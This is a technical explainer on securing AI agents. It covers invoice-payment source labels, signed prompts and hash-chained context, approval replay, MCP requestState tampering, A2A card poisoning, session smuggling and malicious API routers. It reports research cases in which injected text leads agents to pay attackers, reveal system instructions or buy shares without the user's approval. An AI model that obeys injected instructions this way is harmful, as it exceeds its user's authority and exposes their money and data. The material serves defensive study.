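Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the attached invoice." The invoice asks for £640 and gives an account number that appears nowhere else. In a system like CaMeL, the labels would be as follows:

| Item | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to make a payment | User's request | Trusted |
| Text of the invoice | Attachment | Untrusted |
| Amount and account number | Quarantined model's reading of the invoice | Untrusted |

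The plan is sound because the user asked for a payment. The recipient and amount are untrusted, so CaMeLoT's payment rule rejects the plan. If the company relaxes the rule to allow values from invoices, the payment goes through, even if an attacker has replaced the account number with their own. The attacker only has to change some digits, not write an instruction. The labels are accurate and identical whether or not the account number was changed.

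This problem arose in one of ROPE's AgentDyn tasks, in which a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. There was no attack, but ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. It would have refused an attacker's number for the same reason. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something, 83 involved a legitimate value that came only from text an attacker could have written.

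Ma and colleagues distinguish the integrity of a source from its authorisation. A signed advertisement has perfect integrity but no authority over how the user's money is spent. The invoice is a harder case because the user did refer to it. They may have meant "pay whatever account this document gives" or "pay our usual supplier the amount on this document". The label doesn't show which they meant, so the answer has to come from the user or the company's payment rules.

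One solution is to use the invoice only to identify the supplier and take the account number from the company's own records. ROPE has a rule for payments to known accounts. An attacker who altered the invoice could then at worst divert the money to another known supplier. A new supplier would not be in the records, so a person would have to approve its account.

Yocam and colleagues tested such an approval. Their system at first blocked an authorised payment that used an invoice number scanned from an image. After an authorised person marked the number as trusted, the payment went through, and all three ordinary tasks in the test succeeded. Approving an account number this way is safe only if the person checks it against something other than the invoice, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number they already have.

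PIPES would probably accept the altered invoice, since invoices normally contain an account number. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it is the kind of value expected there, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict a more trusted one. The payment amount needs a rule too. In its tests, ROPE restricted where the recipient's details could come from but not where the amount could come from, so an altered invoice could still have made a customer overpay a known supplier.

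## Signed prompts and messages between agents

Source labels work as long as one program handles all of an agent's data. When an agent hands work to another agent, perhaps at another company, the second agent's software can't access the first one's records. A digital signature attached to the message can show who sent it, but an agent that has followed an injected instruction can still produce valid signatures.

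### Authenticated prompts and context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, proposed signing every instruction in an agent's workflow. The user's request becomes the root prompt. The agent then breaks it into steps, each with its own derived prompt. For example, "analyse quarterly sales data" may lead to "search for revenue in Q4_report.pdf". The agent signs each prompt:

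signature = Sign(agent's private key, hash(text, id, parent, policy, metadata))

A derived prompt also carries the text, identifier and signature of its parent prompt and of the root prompt. A verifier can use these to check where the derived prompt came from and compare it with the original request.

The policy lists the resources the agent may use, the resources it may not use, and constraints such as read-only access. Each new prompt combines its parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

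allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

Where the constraints differ, the strictest applies. Before a tool runs, ordinary software called an enforcement point checks the signature and the combined policy, and refuses the call if either check fails.

Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about any chain of prompts:

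1. A derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent.
2. If one prompt's policy denies a resource, so do the policies of all its descendants.
3. No chain is longer than a fixed maximum.
4. If the root prompt's policy denies a resource, no descendant can use it.

The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from how the policies combine. The fourth theorem is a special case of the second, and the third holds because the enforcement point rejects longer chains. The theorems are useful because they don't depend on how the language model behaves, but they describe permissions and not the purpose of a step.

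Authenticated context protects the agent's memory, including its conversation history and tool results. Each context belongs to one user or agent, and others can't update it. Its sequence number rises by one with every tool call. The agent signs the current number with each request, so the enforcement point can reject an old request that someone replays. A hash chain covers the history:

Hₙ₊₁ = hash(Hₙ, signature on the request, result)

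If an attacker inserts "User is admin" into the stored history, the hashes no longer match. But the hash chain can't detect a malicious instruction that arrives in a tool's genuine result. If the agent fetches a web page that contains a hidden command, the command enters the history in the normal way and every hash is correct.

### What a hijacked agent can still sign

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a sales report and email the summary to the sales team. The policy lets the agent read the sales folder and email anyone in the company, but denies access to passwords. The report contains a hidden instruction, which the agent follows:

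| Hidden instruction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Read the password file | Refused, because the root policy denies it |
| Email the report to an outside address | Refused, because the policy allows only company addresses |
| Email every customer's discount to all staff | Allowed |

In the third case, the agent writes a new prompt and signs it. The signature and the parent are genuine, and the policy permits both the file and the recipients. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. Yet in their results, they credit signatures with stopping injections because attackers can't forge them. An attacker doesn't need to forge a signature if the injected text can get the agent to sign.

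The agent signs even the root prompt, so no signature comes from the user. An attacker who took over the agent's software and key could apparently sign a new root with wider permissions. The enforcement point looks up the tool's and organisation's policies itself, so those limits would still apply. A companion paper, Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), likewise accepts that someone who steals a component's key can do whatever the policies allow that component to do. In its design, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so an administrator who forgets to write one leaves a gap.

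Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. The test consists of 24 handwritten attack variants in six categories:

| Category | Variants | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 4 | Signatures and policy |
| Disguised commands | 5 | Checking the reconstructed parameters |
| Rephrased requests | 5 | A language model's comparison with the root prompt |
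| Altered context | 3 | Hash chain |
| Chains of tool calls | 4 | Combined policies |
| Replay | 3 | Sequence numbers and timestamps |

The paper doesn't report how many times each variant was run or how many harmless requests were tested. Even if the variants were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12% despite 24 successes out of 24.

Some of the reported defences are also doubtful. Defending against the rephrased requests depends on a language model's judgement, which cryptography can't guarantee. The appendix attributes the defence against one of these variants to a vote among three models, which the paper elsewhere lists as future work. In another example, a rule against names containing "credential" supposedly blocks a file called cred.txt, although an ordinary text match would let it through. The companion paper also reports perfect results,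 on 174 test cases. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform both papers build on.

### Replaying an approval

Permission limits are often too broad for actions such as payments, which may need the user's approval each time. Suppose Ana has an assistant agent that orders supplies and a payments agent that moves money. On Monday the assistant asks her to approve a £640 payment to a printing firm. She agrees, and her phone signs the message "Ana approves the payment".

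On Tuesday the assistant reads an email with a hidden instruction to send £640 to an attacker. It asks the payments agent to send the money and splices in Ana's signed approval from Monday, which was for a different task. The payments agent checks Ana's signature, finds it genuine and pays the attacker.

A safer approval would be:

Sign(Ana's key, hash(recipient, task, arguments, number, expiry, conversation digest))

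Each field prevents a different kind of reuse:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Ana's payments agent | Using the approval with another agent that trusts Ana |
| Task | Order 4471 | Using it for a different order from the same firm |
| Exact arguments | £640 and the firm's account number | Changing the amount or payee |
| Freshness | A single-use number and a five-minute expiry | Paying twice or much later |
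| Conversation digest | Hash of the messages behind the request | Moving it into a conversation with a different history |

The payments agent must compare these values with the payment it is about to make. It must also record the number as used before paying, or two copies that arrive together could both succeed. The assistant must not have access to Ana's key, or it could approve its own requests.

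The conversation digest is the hardest field to check because the payments agent sees its own messages with the assistant, but not the assistant's conversation with Ana. To verify a digest of that conversation, the payments agent would need a copy, which might contain private information. A digest of only the messages between the two agents would avoid this problem, but it would leave out what Ana saw when she approved.

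In authenticated context, a replayed request fails because its sequence number is out of date. A separate record containing only "approval granted" gives weaker protection. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, such a record expires after five minutes, but the assistant might use it for another payment within that time unless the policy also ties the record to exact arguments.

### Confirming an operation in MCP

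The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes several of these fields. A server can interrupt a tool call to ask the user a question, such as "Delete 3 files?". It sends the question with a string called requestState, which records where it stopped. The client collects the answer, then repeats the original request with the answer and the unchanged string. Servers may ask questions only while handling a client's request, so, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026), every question traces back to something the user or their agent started.

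Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes how a client can exploit an unprotected requestState string. Suppose the string records that the server is at step 1 and will delete files a, b and c. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and replaces the files with /etc/passwd, a system file that lists user accounts. The server then skips the confirmation and deletes a file that nobody approved. The sample string in the Model Context Protocol's release announcement uses plain base64, which anyone can decode and edit, so a developer who copied it would leave the server open to this attack.

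The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to protect the string that the client sends back to them, for example with a MAC, if it affects authorisation, access to resources or business logic. To limit replay, it recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the request's important parameters in the string. A client could still submit the same valid string twice before it expires, so the server has to keep a record of used strings if an operation must happen only once.

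The server can't require the repeated request to use the same TLS connection as the first, because the two may reach different machines. Binding the string to the operation avoids this problem, but the string proves only which question the server asked. The client fills in the answer as an ordinary field, so a compromised client could answer "yes" without asking anyone.

### Tokens, consent and payment mandates

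Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client names its intended server when it requests an access token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service. Lowe's repair of Needham–Schroeder similarly added a name to a message so that it could not be used in another conversation. If the server needs to call another service, it must obtain a separate token rather than pass on the client's.

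The token identifies a server but not a task, so a hijacked agent can use it for any request within its permissions until it expires. DPoP would tie the token to the app's key but not cover the arguments in the request body. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that reuses a person's consent. An MCP server connects many client programs to an outside service, but uses the same client ID for all of them:

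1. The user approves access through a legitimate program. The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser that records consent for the shared ID.
2. An attacker registers a malicious program with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then act as the user.

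The consent covered the shared ID, not the individual program, so the MCP server must ask for separate consent for each program before it contacts the outside service.

Other OAuth standards can make a token more specific. Token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020, lets a token name both the user and the agent acting for them. The token can also list earlier agents in a chain, but services must not use that list to decide whether to grant access. Rich authorization requests, standardised in 2023, can specify a payee and an amount. A 2025 draft on agents acting for users proposes naming the agent when the user gives consent.

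Signed payment mandates tie a user's approval to a purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. This leaves the agent some freedom within those conditions, which an attacker who hijacks the agent can exploit.

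The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | What it ties the message to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP access token | One server | The task and arguments |
| requestState with the recommended fields | One user and one request | Single use, and whether a person answered |
| OAuth token exchange | The user and the current agent | The task and arguments |
| Rich authorization request | An operation, such as a payment to a named payee | The conversation behind it |
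| Mandate for an exact purchase | The items and price | Why the agent chose them |
| Authenticated prompt and context | One context at its current step | Whether the step serves the user's purpose |

None of these ties a message to one TLS connection, and only authenticated context covers the earlier conversation.

### Smuggled instructions between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for delegating work between agents, including agents at different companies. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and address. The company can sign the card to prevent impersonation, but that signature doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later. It also only confirms who wrote the card, not whether its contents are safe. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates how a malicious agent can hide instructions in its card, which the host agent's model then reads while planning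 its work.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, described another attack, which it called agent session smuggling. In its experiments, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant delegated the request to a malicious research agent. Before returning the news, the research agent sent further messages within the same session.

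In the first experiment, the research agent's messages looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's conversation history. In the second, the research agent persuaded the assistant to buy 10 shares without the user's approval. The researchers could see the exchange in a developer's interface, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary.

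Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own experiments and did not consider it a flaw in A2A. Both agents were genuine participants in one session, so channel binding would have succeeded and a transcript hash would have covered every message. The assistant went wrong by following instructions from an agent that was supposed to supply news.

Unit 42 recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the language model can't influence, such as a phone notification. It also suggests comparing each message with the original request and ending the session if the other agent changes the subject. That comparison could miss a well-disguised question, but a clear confirmation would still show the user that a news request had turned into a share purchase.

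*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes a related weakness in MCP, whose sampling feature let a server insert messages into the model's conversation as if the user had written them. An analysis cited in the paper tested 847 attack scenarios and found that MCP's design raised injection success rates by 23% to 41% compared with similar systems without MCP. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages new software from using sampling, though existing software may keep using it for a transition period.

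### API routers

An intermediary can also alter messages between an agent and its language model. Many developers use an API router, a service that gives an agent access to several model providers through one address. The router ends the agent's TLS connection and opens another to the provider, so it can read and change every message it passes between them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that coding agents' replies may contain file edits and shell commands, so a change by the router can affect the developer's project.

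In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two routers tried to avoid detection by attacking only under certain conditions. The researchers planted Amazon cloud credentials as bait, and 17 routers accessed them. One router stole cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had supplied.

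Honest routers can create a similar risk if they pass traffic through other services. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoys, which attracted 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was in a mode that runs commands without asking the user, so a malicious command could have run immediately.

As of April 2026, no provider offered a cryptographic check that a response had arrived unchanged from its model. A provider's signature on each response would reveal changes but would not stop the router from reading secrets in the request. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, instead moved the part of the router that handles messages into a hardware-protected environment. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

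1. A small program on the user's computer sends a nonce to the protected part of the router.
2. The hardware signs evidence containing the nonce, a measurement of the software and a hash of the router's TLS certificate.
3. The program compares the certificate with the one on its connection, and the measurement with the one from its own build of the published source code.
4. If both match, the program releases the request. The protected software forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, then returns the response unchanged.

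The company running the router can still choose accounts and charge for usage, but it can't read or alter the messages. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of attack: changing commands, swapping software packages for malicious lookalikes, attacking only under chosen conditions, and stealing secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, including 2 milliseconds from the protected environment.

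The program checks the evidence before releasing any data, whereas some similar systems check only after receiving a response. This timing matters because a coding agent may start acting on a command before the full response arrives.

Users still have to trust the published code, but the part that handles messages is only 851 lines long. To test whether coding agents could help review it, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version. Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but faults deliberately hidden by a malicious author might be harder to find.

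AEGIS binds its evidence to a certificate and a nonce, so an attacker who extracted the certificate's private key could relay genuine evidence, as in attested TLS. Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware protects this key. The router's operator can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which earlier research has used to reconstruct parts of a model's response. If an injection has already made the model produce a harmful command, AEGIS delivers that command unchanged.

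### Attestation across a chain of agents

AEGIS protects one step between the client and the provider. Larger systems may pass a request through several agents:

user → coordinator → specialist → tool server

Suppose the user's program, a coordinator, a specialist and a tool server each run in protected hardware. Before sending anything, the user's program checks the coordinator's evidence, the coordinator checks the specialist's, and the specialist checks the tool server's. All three checks succeed, but the user's program has seen evidence only from the coordinator.

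To trust the tool server, the user also has to trust the coordinator's and specialist's rules for accepting other machines. The specialist might accept any genuine machine from the hardware maker, including one that an attacker rents. Forough and colleagues explain that the user's trust depends on the claims in each piece of evidence, how the agents delegate work, and whether an intermediary has authority to vouch for others.

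Even if the user asked to see the evidence from every machine, it would not show that the machines had handled the user's request, because the coordinator might attach genuine evidence from one task to the result of another. To prevent this, each agent would have to sign its result together with a digest of the request it received, the task, its own evidence and the signed result from the next agent. The user's program could then check each connection in the chain.

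Those checks would still need fresh evidence and a way to revoke a compromised agent. They might also reveal private details, because the user can't verify a message's digest without seeing the message. Even if the chain were complete and every machine ran approved software, one of the models could still follow an injected instruction.

In a survey published in May 2026, Forough and colleagues found no scheme that combines all these checks with limits on what each agent may delegate. At the time, MCP and A2A had no standard fields for hardware evidence. Some research systems cover parts of the problem. Omega includes a digest of an agent's software and configuration in its messages so that other agents can check it before cooperating. BlockA2A records agents' actions in a shared ledger and can revoke their permissions.
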